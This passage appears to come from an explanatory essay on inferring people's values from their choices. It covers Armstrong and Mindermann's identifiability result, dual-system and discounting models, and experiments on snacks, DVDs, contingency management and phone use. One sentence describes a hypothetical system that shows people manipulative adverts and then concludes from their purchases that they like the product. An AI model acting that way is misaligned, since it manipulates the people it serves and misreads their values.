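As *p* rises, sessions get longer and each visit is worth less to the user. Sessions are longest at the point where a visit is worth nothing to her, and if the platform raises *p* any further, she quits. Its staff would see usage climb steadily and then collapse, with no warning in the session lengths.

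The platform could also have reached six items by making its content interesting for longer. With *p* at 0 and *q* at 5/6, an average session has six items and is worth 3.6. With *p* at 0.5 and *q* at 0.8, an average session also has six items but is worth only 2, so average session length doesn't distinguish the two cases.

A change can also lengthen both phases. With *v* and *W* fixed, each extra item in the first phase adds *v* − *W*, and each extra item in the second subtracts *W*. The longer session is therefore worse for her if the second phase grows by more than (*v* − *W*)/*W* times as much as the first, a ratio of 0.6 in this example. If the first phase grows from five items to six and the second from one to two, the session's value falls from 2 to 1.6.

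Gripping content may also be more enjoyable, so a platform should not necessarily make its content as easy to put down as possible. Suppose that *v* rises with *p*, so that *v* = 1.6 + 0.8*p*. A visit is then worth 3 when *p* is 0 and peaks at 4 when *p* is 0.5. Its value then falls, reaching zero when *p* is about 0.87 and an average session has 11.5 items. A platform that maximised session length would raise *p* above 0.5, the level that is best for the user.

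Kleinberg and colleagues derive these results mathematically, without data on real users. They also assume that users can accurately estimate what a visit will be worth to them, so nobody in the model keeps returning to a platform that makes her worse off. People who open an app out of habit may keep returning anyway. If so, the model is too optimistic, and even someone who uses a platform every day may not be getting anything she values from it.

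### When the least-chosen option is the best

The models so far infer values from sequences of steps or from the length of a session. Masatlioglu and Vu (2025), in *Decision Making under Dual-System Thinking*, use single choices from menus. They suppose that system 2 controls a choice with probability λ and always picks the best option. Otherwise system 1 picks at random, with each option's chance proportional to a weight *w* that reflects how familiar or eye-catching it is. The probability of choosing option *x* from a menu is

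$$P(x) = (1-\lambda)\,\frac{w(x)}{\sum_y w(y)} + \lambda\,[x \text{ is best}]$$

The last bracket is 1 if *x* is the best option on the menu and 0 otherwise. System 1's part is the Boltzmann rule in another form, with *w* in place of the exponential of utility.

Adapting their numerical example to a cafe, suppose the best option for a customer is fruit salad, followed by a donut, a muffin and a croissant. System 2 is in control a fifth of the time. The fruit salad has a weight of 0.1 and each pastry has 0.3. When the menu has only fruit salad and a donut, she picks the fruit salad with probability

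$$0.8 \times \frac{0.1}{0.4} + 0.2 = 0.4$$

With a muffin added, she picks the fruit salad 31% of the time and each pastry 34%. She picks the fruit salad least often on every menu of two or three options that includes it, so an observer who ranked the options by how often she chose them would put it last.

The evidence for ranking fruit salad first is that its odds against a donut rise when a muffin is added, from about 0.67 (0.4 to 0.6) to about 0.92. Under the Boltzmann rule alone, a third option would not change these odds. They rise here because system 2's share of choices goes entirely to the best option, however many others there are. With all four options on the menu, fruit salad becomes the most popular, at 28% against 24% for each pastry.

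Masatlioglu and Vu prove that, if people choose by this rule, their choices from every menu of two or three options determine system 1's weights, system 2's ranking and λ. This is a strong result because the observer needs no information about discounting or timing. But it holds only if the rule is right, and other processes can produce the same change in odds.

Similarity between options can also change how often one is chosen over another. Suppose another customer has no system 2 in this sense. She wants something fresh half the time and something sweet the other half, and doesn't care which pastry she gets. With fruit salad and a donut on the menu, she picks each half the time. When the cafe adds muffins, she still picks fruit salad half the time but picks the donut only a quarter of the time. The odds of her choosing fruit salad over the donut double, but only because she now splits her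 sweet choices between two pastries. An observer using the dual-system rule could mistake this for evidence that careful thought favours fruit salad.

Masatlioglu and Vu fitted their rule to real choices. In one experiment, 88 people chose between payments in Dutch guilders, ranging from 7 guilders in a week to 10 in seven weeks. The rule fitted the choice frequencies better than a standard Boltzmann model and slightly better than a more flexible one with twice as many free parameters.

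However, these data didn't reveal system 2's ranking, because the experiment offered only pairs and the method needs menus of three to work it out. Masatlioglu and Vu instead assumed that system 2 prefers whichever payment comes sooner, which was the most common pattern in individual answers. With this assumption, the fitted weights made system 1 favour the larger, later payments, whereas most two-system models have an impatient system 1 and a patient system 2. The good fit is therefore not evidence that system 2 in this model represents anyone's reflective values.

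The data also pooled everyone's answers, so the estimate that system 2 controlled about 62% of choices could reflect a conflict within each person, or just a majority who liked early payments and a minority who preferred to wait.

### People who are still finding out what they like

A person may also choose badly because she doesn't yet know what she likes. Someone who has just moved to a city might try a dozen restaurants before settling on a favourite. An observer would be wrong to treat her early visits as either lapses or settled preferences. Abdel Sadek and colleagues worked out what an observer can infer from such a person's choices under two assumptions about how she learns.

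They first assume only that she has *no regret*, meaning that her average shortfall compared with always making the best choice shrinks towards zero. The observer can then identify her favourite by predicting that she will repeat her last choice. But no method is guaranteed to recover how much she likes the alternatives. If Thai food is her favourite, she may eat it every night whether she finds Indian food nearly as good or hates it. A recommender that knew only her favourite could not tell which alternative to suggest when the Thai restaurant was closed.

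Their other assumption is that her choices settle into the Boltzmann pattern as her estimates of each restaurant approach the truth. Under this assumption, she sometimes picks a place she likes less, and an observer who knows her sensitivity, β, can calculate how much less from how often she picks each place. If she learns quickly enough, the observer's average error shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of meals, so 100 times as many meals cut it to about a tenth.

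Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved these results but did not test them on people. The second result also assumes that experience brings a person's estimates closer to her true rewards. That is plausible for someone choosing between restaurants, but much less so for a daily smoker who wants to quit, because her choices can settle into a steady pattern without moving closer to what she would endorse.

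## Why choices alone cannot show which values are a person's own

Peysakhovich's algorithm could separate a liking for donuts from an impulse to eat them because he gave it the equation that combined the two. Someone observing a real person has no such equation and has to infer both that person's values and how she acts on them from the same choices. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove that no amount of behaviour is enough, on its own, to separate the two.

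### Planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person with two functions, a reward function *R* and a planner *p*. The planner turns rewards into behaviour, so it contains all her reasoning, biases and lapses of will. The result is her policy π, which specifies what she does in every situation:

$$p(R) = \pi$$

The observer sees only π. This is like knowing that two numbers multiply to 12 and having to work out what they are. Suppose a woman takes a donut instead of an apple at 4 p.m. At least three explanations fit:

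| Explanation | Value of donut | Value of apple | How she chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational donut lover | 1 | 0 | Takes what she values more |
| Weak-willed dieter | 0 | 1 | Adds 2 to the value of anything sweet that she can smell, then takes the highest |
| Minimiser | 0 | 1 | Takes what she values less |

A helpful assistant would offer donuts to the first woman and apples to the other two.

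Watching her for longer doesn't settle the matter, because each explanation can be adjusted to fit what she does. If she turns down donuts in the morning, perhaps the donut lover enjoys them only in the afternoon, the dieter can't smell them until the bakery starts its second batch, or the minimiser values donuts more than apples before noon. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what she would do in every possible situation, so more watching would reveal nothing new. Their one-line proof pairs any reward function with a planner that ignores it and always produces her actual behaviour, so every reward function can be made to fit perfectly.

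Random variation in her choices doesn't help identify her values either. Under the Boltzmann rule, a woman takes the donut 88% of the time if she values it one unit more than the apple and has a sensitivity of 2, or if she values it one unit less and has a sensitivity of −2.

Mistakes about the reward function could cause large losses. Suppose rewards range from −1 to 1 and an assistant must serve a person a donut or an apple. If it always serves donuts, but she values donuts at −1 and apples at 1, she loses 2 units each time. Tossing a coin reduces the worst expected loss to 1, and no other method does better. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem to generalise this, showing that whatever an assistant does, some reward function that fits the person's behaviour makes its expected loss at least half of the largest possible loss.

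### Why simplicity does not help

When several theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given planner and reward function.

Suppose the shortest program that reproduces everything the woman does has 10,000 characters. Any planner and reward function that fit her behaviour must together be nearly that long, because running the planner on the reward function also reproduces her behaviour. An observer can build a fitting pair by adding only a line or two to that program, so the pair is close to the shortest possible. One such pair gives every action a reward of 0 and has a planner that produces her behaviour regardless of reward. Another gives a reward of 1 to whatever she does and 0 to everything else, with a planner that takes the action with the highest immediate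 reward. The first pair implies that she values nothing, and the second implies that she has never made a mistake.

A sensible account of the dieter would also have to specify which of her choices were lapses and how serious they were. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this takes a lot of extra information. They cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for various goods. A sensible account of their choices would have to quantify this bias for each person and product, and explain why it seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as irrational, and sometimes change their minds about it after hearing an argument.

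This part of the case is a conjecture, as Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge, because nobody has a formal definition of a sensible account. But simplicity would fail even if the conjecture were false. For any planner *p*, there is an opposite planner −*p* that treats every reward as a cost and every cost as a reward. Reversing both the planner and the rewards leaves behaviour unchanged:

$$(-p)(-R) = p(R)$$

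An account that reverses both a woman's values and the way she acts on them needs only two extra minus signs, so we can't use simplicity to tell whether she pursues her values or works against them. Counting the running time of the program that describes her, as well as its length, does not solve the problem. A programmer could design a language in which the sensible account was very short, but would need to know the right answer first.

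### Assumptions about what counts as a mistake

Nobody seriously believes that people are minimisers, who choose what they value least. If a friend runs for a train and misses it, we don't conclude that she wanted to miss it. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. They call these *normative assumptions*, and we cannot infer them from behaviour alone.

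Different assumptions favour different explanations of the donut. If people are usually good at getting what they want, the minimiser is unlikely, but the donut lover looks more plausible than the dieter. If a choice that someone calmly regrets is probably a mistake, the dieter becomes more plausible. Neither assumption is always true, because people have lapses and can regret good decisions.

The second assumption uses what the woman says, but speech is also behaviour, so the theorem still applies. A donut lover might express regret only because her doctor is listening. An observer who treats her words as better evidence of her values than her purchases is making a normative assumption, though often a reasonable one.

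Knowing how someone reaches a decision can also help. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice has a very strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and have concluded from his confident manner that his hand is better. These goals are opposites, but they lead to the same action. If Alice were a computer program, an observer could check whether she estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner. The observer would still have to know what each part of the program represented, which is much harder to establish for a brain.

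Treating system 2 as a person's true self is another normative assumption. For Peysakhovich's dieter with a control cost of 3, the donut comes out one unit ahead of the kale smoothie. A woman with no inner conflict who adds three times system 1's reward to system 2's would value the donut at −1 + 3 = 2 and the kale at 1, so she would choose the donut by the same margin. She would also match the dieter's orders for tomorrow if she discounted taste by a factor of 0.6 a day and health by a factor of 0.99. Eating the donut is a failure of self-control for the dieter but the best choice for the woman. Two-system models assume the first interpretation when they count only system 2's rewards as a benefit to the person.

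### Rewards, patience and beliefs

Economists face a version of this problem even when they assume that people plan rationally. They call a quantity *identifiable* if enough data of a given kind would determine it. Rawat and Rust explain that, without further restrictions, choices do not identify a person's rewards, discount factor and beliefs together.

Suppose a woman's purchases put the donut one unit of value ahead of the apple. The apple is worth 0, and the donut gives her 2 units of pleasure now and *h* units of harm a period later. With a discount factor of γ, the observer knows only that

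$$2 - \gamma h = 1$$

She might have a γ of 1 and consider the harm worth 1 unit, a γ of 0.5 and consider it worth 2, or a γ of 0.1 and consider it worth 10. In the last case she cares ten times as much about the harm as in the first, but buys donuts just as often. She could also care a lot about the harm but doubt that it will happen.

Economists get an answer by adding restrictions. They may fix the discount factor in advance, assume people's beliefs match the real probabilities, or assume a known reward for one action in each situation. Rawat and Rust describe a study of serialised fiction that assumed readers get a reward of zero when they stop reading. That is plausible for someone with a pleasant evening to return to. But if a reader is trying not to think about a bereavement, stopping may be worse than zero for her, and an economist using the model would mistake her relief for enjoyment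 of the story.

A wrong restriction can still fit the data perfectly. Rawat and Rust show that an observer can always set the reward for each action to the logarithm of its probability. If the woman takes the donut 88% of the time, the rewards are −0.13 for the donut and −2.12 for the apple. With a sensitivity of 1, these rewards reproduce her choices exactly. They also imply that every future situation is equally valuable to her, so the model would predict no change if a new recipe made donuts harmless.

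Watching her in a new environment can therefore help. Rawat and Rust cite a proof that behaviour in two sufficiently different environments can identify rewards up to a constant. But the observer must already know how she plans. Otherwise, Armstrong and Mindermann's problem remains however many environments the observer sees. A model that doesn't fully identify the rewards may still be useful, because some of its predictions about new situations are reliable.

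### When people discount unevenly

Present bias adds a further difficulty, which Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, illustrate with a gym membership. Joining has a reward of −1, exercising −16 and enjoying the benefits 30. Going home is worth 0. With hyperbolic discounting and *k* at 1, the plan to join and exercise is worth

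$$-1 - \frac{16}{2} + \frac{30}{3} = 1$$

Once she has joined, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, and she would rather go home. A naive planner joins and never exercises, while a sophisticated planner foresees that she wouldn't exercise and doesn't join. Skalse and Abate add a third type, the *resolute* planner, who sticks to her original plan and exercises.

Suppose the observer knows that the woman is naive and exactly how she discounts. Two very different sets of rewards would still produce the same behaviour:

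| | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for joining | −1 | 1 |
| Reward for exercising | −16 | −1 |
| Reward from the benefits | 30 | 0 |
| Value of joining, before she joins | 1 | 1 |
| Value of exercising, once she has joined | −1 | −1 |
| Total for joining and exercising, without discounting | 13 | 0 |
| Total for joining and going home, without discounting | −1 | 1 |

With a sensitivity of 1, each woman would join 73% of the time and, having joined, exercise 27% of the time. But the first would be much better off exercising, by her own undiscounted rewards, while the second only likes joining. An assistant that urged both of them to go to the gym would help only the first.

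Skalse and Abate prove that this ambiguity arises in nearly all environments where every sequence of actions ends after a limited number of steps. In these environments, some other reward function produces the same behaviour but has a different best policy under exponential discounting. The exception is when both kinds of discounting give the same relative weight to the next step. A builder who tries to learn someone's rewards from her impatient choices may therefore be unable to work out what she would do if she were patient.

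The proof allows any reward for any step, but real observers often know more about the rewards. If this observer knew that joining was worth −1 to her, they could work out the other rewards, −16 and 30, from the two values in the table. One reliable fact from outside her choices would therefore distinguish the women, which no number of further gym visits would do.

### Learning biases from data

One response is to let a neural network learn the planner, so that nobody has to guess which biases people have. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tested this idea in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*. In their example, a student starts a paper a month before the deadline, expecting it to take two weeks, but finishes late because she underestimated the work. A model that assumed present bias instead might infer that she enjoys long nights of writing, and that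 deleting her draft would let her enjoy writing it again.

The researchers simulated people moving around a grid to reach rewards. Some were present-biased, some could see only nearby rewards, and others underestimated or overestimated the risk of slipping. A neural network learned how each kind of person turned rewards into movements, and the researchers then worked backwards through the network to estimate the rewards.

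They couldn't avoid assumptions. They first assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks, but this alone didn't rule out the minimiser. So in one version, they also had the network start with tasks whose rewards they already knew. In the other, they also assumed that people plan nearly optimally.

Learning the planner could work better than assuming the wrong bias. But the neural network only approximated a planner, and its errors were much larger than the benefit. An exact planning model with slightly wrong assumptions did better than the learned one. Shah and colleagues recommend combining data with what psychologists know about human biases.

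More accurate networks could reduce those errors, but they wouldn't remove the need for assumptions. To use the first version on the donut buyer, a builder would need tasks where her goal is obvious, such as winning a board game for money. The builder would then have to assume that she makes the same kinds of mistakes at the bakery as in the game. Shah and colleagues themselves think people probably have different biases in different tasks.

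A builder who correctly identifies a person's bias can use it to infer values that rational behaviour would hide. *Human irrationality* describes a person who can either move away from a hole or risk falling in to reach one of two rewards. A rational person moves away whichever reward she values more, so her choice doesn't show which one that is. An over-optimistic person risks the fall to reach the one she prefers.

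### Whether there are stable preferences to find

All these methods assume that a person has a consistent set of values for the observer to recover. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) challenge that assumption in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*. They criticise a common approach in behavioural economics, which treats inconsistent choices as mistakes and tries to reconstruct what people would have chosen if they had reasoned correctly. They call this approach *preference purification* and argue that it implicitly models a person as a rational agent inside a psychological shell that distorts the agent's choices.

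A cafeteria customer might take cake when cake is at the front of the counter and fruit when fruit is at the front. Better reasoning could correct a false belief about calories, but it might not tell her which dessert she prefers, because she may just like the look of whatever she sees first. If so, someone who builds a system to "correct" her choices will be inventing a preference for her.

*The econ within or the econ above* defends purification by distinguishing procedural rationality, which concerns how well a person reasons, from structural rationality, which concerns whether her attitudes fit together. It argues that purification needs only structural rationality, so it doesn't require a hidden rational agent. This seems right. The customer is inconsistent if she also believes that a dessert's position shouldn't matter, and an observer can point this out without imagining a second person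 inside her. But she could become consistent by always taking cake or by always taking fruit, and consistency doesn't favour either.

Psychologists have found many cases in which people seem to form preferences while answering questions about them, and *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews this research. People judge a medical treatment more favourably when told its survival rate than when told the equivalent death rate. Their apparent preferences can also depend on whether researchers ask them to choose between options, rate each option or put a price on it. Choosing can also change a preference, since people often come to like the chosen option more and the rejected one less.

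That last effect is strongest when people start with weak or uncertain preferences, so the evidence is consistent with people having settled views on some matters and none on others. A lifelong vegetarian is unlikely to order steak just because it comes first on the menu, but she may have no fixed ranking of the desserts.

Kanwal and Tran also distinguish several layers of preference, including immediate wants, practical goals, a person's sense of who she is, and abstract values. They point out that it is unclear which layer should have authority. And if preferences form through interaction, a system may change them by asking about them. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a system that shows people manipulative adverts and then concludes from their purchases that they really like the product.

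Kanwal and Tran suggest that a system should satisfy people within limits on how it may change them. One proposed limit is that a person looking back at the end of the interaction should not reject what has happened. On its own, this limit would allow any change the system could persuade her to accept, so they also want limits on manipulation. Their paper is a theoretical sketch with no experiments, and someone would still have to decide which changes are acceptable.

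The economist Douglas Bernheim accepts that people may construct their preferences by forming judgements as they choose, but he denies that an observer needs to find a ranking that existed beforehand. In his view, if a person understands her options, her choice expresses a judgement about what is good for her, even if she has only just formed it. An observer can respect the judgements she makes consistently and leave the others unresolved.

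### Comparing only the choices that survive

Bernheim and Antonio Rangel turned this idea into a rule in *Beyond Revealed Preference* (2009). The observer first sets aside choices there is good reason to distrust. One option then ranks above another if the person never picks the second when the first is also available. If she sometimes picks each when both are available, the observer leaves them unranked.

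Suppose a woman makes three choices, each time between a donut, an apple and a stale muffin:

| Choice | Circumstances | What she takes |
|---|---|---|
| A | At the counter at 4 p.m., with a sign that wrongly describes the donuts as sugar-free | Donut |
| B | At the counter at 4 p.m., with a correct sign and a strong smell of baking | Donut |
| C | By phone at noon, for delivery at 4 p.m. | Apple |

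With all three choices included, the donut and the apple both rank above the muffin, which she never takes. They are unranked relative to each other because she has taken each when the other was available. This rule ignores how often she chooses each one, so taking the donut twice and the apple once doesn't put the donut ahead.

The observer then learns that she had read and believed the false sign. This is evidence from outside the choice that she misunderstood what she was getting, so the observer removes choice A. The donut and the apple are still unranked, because B and C conflict. If the observer also removes B, the apple ranks above the donut. Removing C instead, perhaps because the phone menu was confusing, reverses that order.

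As long as the remaining choices still offer both options, removing choices can rank options that were unranked, but it can never reverse a ranking. The muffin stays at the bottom whatever the observer decides about the smell. This rule is cautious, but someone who wants a particular answer about the donut can still get it by finding a reason to discard the choice that conflicts with it. To discard a choice, Bernheim and Rangel therefore require evidence about how she made it, such as what she noticed or believed, and not just the observer's disapproval of donuts.

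The false sign is an easy case because it misled her about a fact, but the smell is harder because she knew exactly what she was buying. A brain scan or questionnaire might show that the smell increased her craving without increasing her enjoyment, but that wouldn't settle whether her choice should be disqualified. Saying that it should requires a normative assumption of the kind that Armstrong and Mindermann describe. Bernheim and Rangel's rule makes this assumption explicit and ties it to a particular choice, so the woman herself could dispute it.

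The rule also can't detect a value that a person never manages to act on. A smoker who wants to quit may take a cigarette every time she has the chance, at home or at work, calm or stressed. An observer with no reason to discard those choices will rank smoking above not smoking, and one who discards them all will have no choices left to compare. Either way, the ranking doesn't reflect her wish to quit.

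## Choices made in advance, commitments and second thoughts

A smoker who takes a cigarette at every opportunity might choose differently if the choice were offered in another way. She might turn down next week's cigarettes today, take a small payment instead of a cigarette, or pay to have her supply locked away. These choices are also behaviour, so Armstrong and Mindermann's proof still applies, and a builder has to justify giving any of them extra weight. But varying when and how she chooses can at least show which of her choices depend on the moment.

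### Two ways of measuring value

*Contingency Management and Deliberative Decision-Making Processes* (Regier and Redish, 2015) compares two ways of measuring how much a person or animal values something. One is to offer a single option and make it harder to get until the person or animal gives up. The other is to offer two options and record which one they pick.

Experimenters often use the single-option method with rats. One lever press earns the first reward, two presses earn the second, four earn the third, and so on, so the tenth reward takes 512 presses. Rats in experiments by Serge Ahmed kept working for cocaine well past the number of presses at which they gave up on saccharin, a sweetener. When the same kind of experiment offered both levers at once, the rats preferred saccharin. An observer relying on revealed preference would rank cocaine first from the single-lever data and saccharin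 first from the two-lever data.

Regier and Redish attribute the conflict to different systems controlling behaviour in the two situations. A rat with one lever can carry on or stop without considering any alternative. A rat with two levers has options to compare, and Regier and Redish argue that this engages deliberation, their term for goal-directed planning.

Noise could also produce conflicting rankings. Suppose 60 people mildly prefer an apple to a donut and 40 strongly prefer the donut. If everyone picks their favourite 90% of the time, 58 of the 100 choices are apples on average. Now suppose a researcher asks them to price each snack instead, which people find harder. Those with the mild preference price the apple higher only 55% of the time, while those with the strong preference still price the donut higher 90% of the time. On average, only 37 of the 100 people now price the apple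 higher, although nobody's preferences have changed.

In *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise*, O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues (2026) work out which combinations of choices and valuations stable preferences could produce. They then examine 323 earlier experiments in which people compared a safer lottery with a riskier one. Even under their strictest assumptions about noise, they could rule out stable preferences in only 20% of the experiments. In newer data that linked each person's choices to their own valuations, a more powerful test rejected stable preferences in about 80% of 84 groups of experiments. But that test also assumes a particular pattern of noise, and the deviations had no consistent direction. These results concern lotteries, not drugs or food, but they show that a conflict between two measures does not prove that two systems produced it.

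### Paying people not to take drugs

*Contingency management* treats addiction by rewarding patients for staying off drugs. In one version, patients earn a voucher for each drug-free urine sample. In a study that Regier and Redish describe, the first clean sample earned $2.50 and each one after it earned $1.50 more than the last, reaching about $16 by the end of the first month. The treatment reduces drug use, though these sums are small compared with what patients spend on drugs.

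The usual explanation is that the voucher makes the drug more expensive, because a patient who uses the drug loses the voucher. Regier and Redish tested whether this added expense was enough. They assumed that a patient spends $99 a day on cocaine at $5 a unit, or about 20 units. Losing a $2.50 voucher then adds 13 cents to the price of each unit. Other researchers had asked regular cocaine users how much they would buy at different prices. Based on those answers, an extra 13 cents a unit should reduce consumption by 1.6%. The larger voucher at the end of the first month adds 82 cents a unit, which should reduce consumption by 17%.

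Regier and Redish made the same kind of prediction for 27 studies of the treatment. The observed effect was larger than predicted in 21 of them, and the median prediction was 43% of the observed effect.

They propose that the voucher changes the choice a patient faces. Without it, she can take the drug now or abstain for the sake of her health and family, benefits that are distant and hard to picture. The voucher gives her something definite to compare with the drug. Some clinics use a prize draw instead, with a 68% chance of a prize worth about $1 and a 0.4% chance of one worth $100. These draws work about as well as vouchers although they pay out less, perhaps because the clinic displays the prizes in a cabinet.

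This is a hypothesis, and the comparison behind it is rough. The price data came from one group of cocaine users, whereas the 27 studies covered drugs from alcohol to stimulants. Patients in treatment also have other reasons to stop and often receive other help. Still, a patient who gives up cocaine for a $2.50 voucher probably wanted to stop already, and the voucher made it easier to act on that wish. Her choice doesn't show that she values the cocaine at less than $2.50.

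The wording of an option can have a similar effect. Regier and Redish cite an experiment in which people discounted €35 next month less steeply when it was paired with a specific occasion, such as a holiday in Paris. A model that infers values from a choice between a donut and "better health" may therefore underestimate how much people care about their health. Describing the health option as walking upstairs without getting out of breath would make the comparison fairer.

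### Snacks chosen a week ahead

Choosing in advance removes the immediate reward without changing the options. In *Predicting Hunger*, Read and van Leeuwen (1998) offered free snacks to 200 employees in Amsterdam, who did not know they were in an experiment. They chose between fruit (apples and bananas) and unhealthy snacks such as chocolate bars and crisps, to be delivered a week later. When the researchers came back, they let everyone choose again.

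The researchers also varied hunger. Some employees made the advance choice just after lunch and others late in the afternoon, and the delivery came at one of the same two times. This gave four groups of 50:

| When choosing ahead | At delivery | Chose fruit a week ahead | Share of these who switched to an unhealthy snack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry | Hungry | 11 | 82% |
| After lunch | Hungry | 23 | 82% |
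| Hungry | After lunch | 28 | 69% |
| After lunch | After lunch | 37 | 62% |

Altogether, 99 people chose fruit in advance, and about 70 of them switched to an unhealthy snack on the day. Of the 101 who had chosen an unhealthy snack, only about five switched to fruit. If people had simply been choosing at random some of the time, roughly equal numbers should have switched each way.

Present bias predicts this pattern, because the pleasure of chocolate is immediate on the day but not a week before. A difference in hunger can't explain all of it, since people switched even when equally hungry, or equally full, on both occasions.

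Choosing fruit in advance isn't necessarily a considered choice. Planning to eat an apple next week takes no self-control today, so people may choose what they think they ought to want. Read and van Leeuwen compare their participants to smokers who promise to quit after one last cigarette. Such people know how strong the desire is, but demand more self-control from their future selves than they are willing to show now.

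Advance choices also give a builder a reason to leave many indulgences alone. Of the 50 people who were hungry both times, 39 chose an unhealthy snack a week ahead, and about 37 of those chose one again on the day. Their plans and actions did not conflict, so a model that treated every unhealthy snack as a lapse would usually be wrong.

### Mistakes by the calm self

A plan can also be wrong because the planner doesn't know what she will want. George Loewenstein calls this an *empathy gap*, since imagining oneself in another state resembles imagining what another person feels. Read and van Leeuwen describe an experiment in which Loewenstein and his colleagues offered people either a chocolate bar or the answers to a quiz. People who chose before trying the quiz were much more likely to take the chocolate than people who chose afterwards, when they had become curious. The first group had underestimated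 how much they would want the answers.

The snack experiment measured such a gap in both directions. Among people choosing a snack for a time when they would be hungry, 39 of 50 chose an unhealthy one if they were already hungry, compared with 27 if they had just eaten lunch. Among those choosing for after lunch, 22 of 50 chose an unhealthy snack while hungry and 13 while full. People partly allowed for their future hunger, but their present hunger also influenced their choice, even though it was irrelevant.

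People can misjudge their future tastes in calmer matters too. Read and Loewenstein found that people who chose several snacks in advance picked more variety than they turned out to want when it was time to eat. Someone who plans five different lunches for the week may find on Wednesday that she would like Monday's lunch again. Giving her the planned lunch instead would override a preference that didn't need correcting.

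A builder can reduce this problem by asking the person to choose for the future while she is in the same state she will be in then. The donut buyer could choose at 4 p.m., while hungry, what to eat at 4 p.m. the following week. If she chooses an apple, she isn't just forgetting what an afternoon without a donut feels like. An apple chosen right after a large lunch is weaker evidence of her reflective values.

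### Films that wait by the television

In *Highbrow Films Gather Dust*, Milkman, Rogers and Bazerman (2009) compared plans with actions without running an experiment. They studied 4,474 customers of Quickflix, an Australian online service that posted DVDs to its subscribers. Customers listed the films they wanted, kept up to three at a time, and paid no late fees. They therefore chose films in advance when they listed them, then chose again on the evening they picked one of the three to watch.

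The researchers had 145 volunteers rate how much each film was a "should" film, with long-term benefits, and a "want" film, with short-term ones. They used ratings for 500 films to estimate scores for the rest of the catalogue from features such as genre. The customers rented 101,545 DVDs over four months and, on average, kept "should" films slightly longer than "want" films. For two of the most extreme titles, the model predicted that a customer would keep *Kokoda Frontline*, a 1942 war documentary, about a day and a half longer than *Alien vs. Predator*.

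Customers also sometimes returned two films in the reverse of the order they rented them. They did this in 13.3% of pairs when the first film was more of a "should" film than the second, and in 11.3% when it was less of one. About 54% of the 1,478 reversals therefore delayed the film that was more of a "should" film, compared with about 50% if this difference between the films had no effect. The pattern is real across thousands of rentals, but we can infer almost nothing about one customer from a single reversal.

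The delay also doesn't show that the customer valued the documentary more, since she may have been waiting for an evening when she wasn't tired. Milkman and colleagues reply that the extra delay shrank as customers gained experience, which shouldn't have happened if waiting had always been the best policy. They suggest that customers learned to control their present bias. But customers might have learned which documentaries they really wanted to see, which would mean that the mistake was in their early lists.

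The scores also came from strangers, and a viewer may see the same films differently. A film student, for example, may love horror films for the craft and watch documentaries only to unwind. To interpret her list, a builder would need to know which films she thinks she should watch.

### Separating habit from lack of self-control

A heavy phone user might be following a habit, failing to resist temptation, or doing what she wants. *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) reports an experiment designed to separate habit from temptation. About 2,000 American adults installed an app that recorded how long they used Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

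The researchers offered a random quarter of them $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks. These people reduced their use by 56 minutes a day, or 39%, compared with a control group. After the payments stopped, they still used the apps 19 minutes less a day for the next three weeks and 12 minutes less for the three weeks after that. They were no longer being paid to cut back, so using the apps less had apparently weakened their demand for them.

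Some participants, chosen in a separate random draw, received a tool for limiting their use of each app. Changes to the limits took effect only the next day, so people had to decide before they were tempted. They had no financial reason to set limits, yet 78% set limits that restricted their use. People without a self-control problem would have little use for such limits, because they could just stop. Over 12 weeks, access to the tool reduced use by 22 minutes a day, or 16%.

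The economic model behind the experiment adds a term for temptation. Suppose *x* hours of use today are worth

$$u(x) = (3 + 0.5h)\,x - x^2$$

to a woman who used her phone for *h* hours yesterday. If she used it for two hours yesterday, the formula is highest at two hours today, so she could go on like this indefinitely. With the phone in her hand, she acts as if every hour were worth 2 more. She now uses it for three hours. Those three hours strengthen her habit, so the next day she uses it for 3.25, and her use eventually settles at about 3.33. Temptation accounts for the extra 1.33 hours, but a quarter of that comes from the habit it fed.

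Allcott and colleagues fitted a fuller version of this model to their results. They estimate that without self-control problems people would use the apps 48 minutes less a day in the long run, a reduction of 31%. That is more than double the 22-minute reduction from the limits, because lower use gradually weakens the habit. The 48-minute estimate depends on assumptions about demand and habits, while the experiment measured the 22 minutes directly.

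"Habit" here has the economists' meaning, which is that use today increases demand tomorrow, whether because of an automatic response or because the user has found better accounts to follow. Psychologists would want to know whether she keeps opening the app once it has nothing to offer, which this experiment did not test. The later reductions therefore don't show that the earlier use was worthless to her.

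*Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), a later policy brief, estimates that self-control problems add less than 10 minutes of use a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. About 42% had said beforehand that they didn't want to change their phone use. Cutting everyone's use by 31% would therefore be a poor way to respect their values.

Lower use also had modest benefits. Payments improved an overall measure of well-being by 0.09 standard deviations, mainly because people could concentrate better, while happiness and life satisfaction did not clearly change. But people who had the tool or the payments said their use was closer to their ideal, which is a more direct sign of endorsement.

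The surveys encouraged people to set their limits by first asking for their ideal screen time. Allcott and colleagues think the tool alone would have had a smaller effect. But asking first is useful for a preference model, because its builder can then compare a person's stated ideal, limit and recorded behaviour.

### What a commitment is evidence of

A person who sets a limit on herself, or agrees to pay a penalty if she breaks a promise, constrains her later choices. This commitment is better evidence of what she endorses than an idle plan, because she gives something up to make it. In the phone experiment, participants were willing to give up an average of $4.20 to keep the tool for another three weeks.

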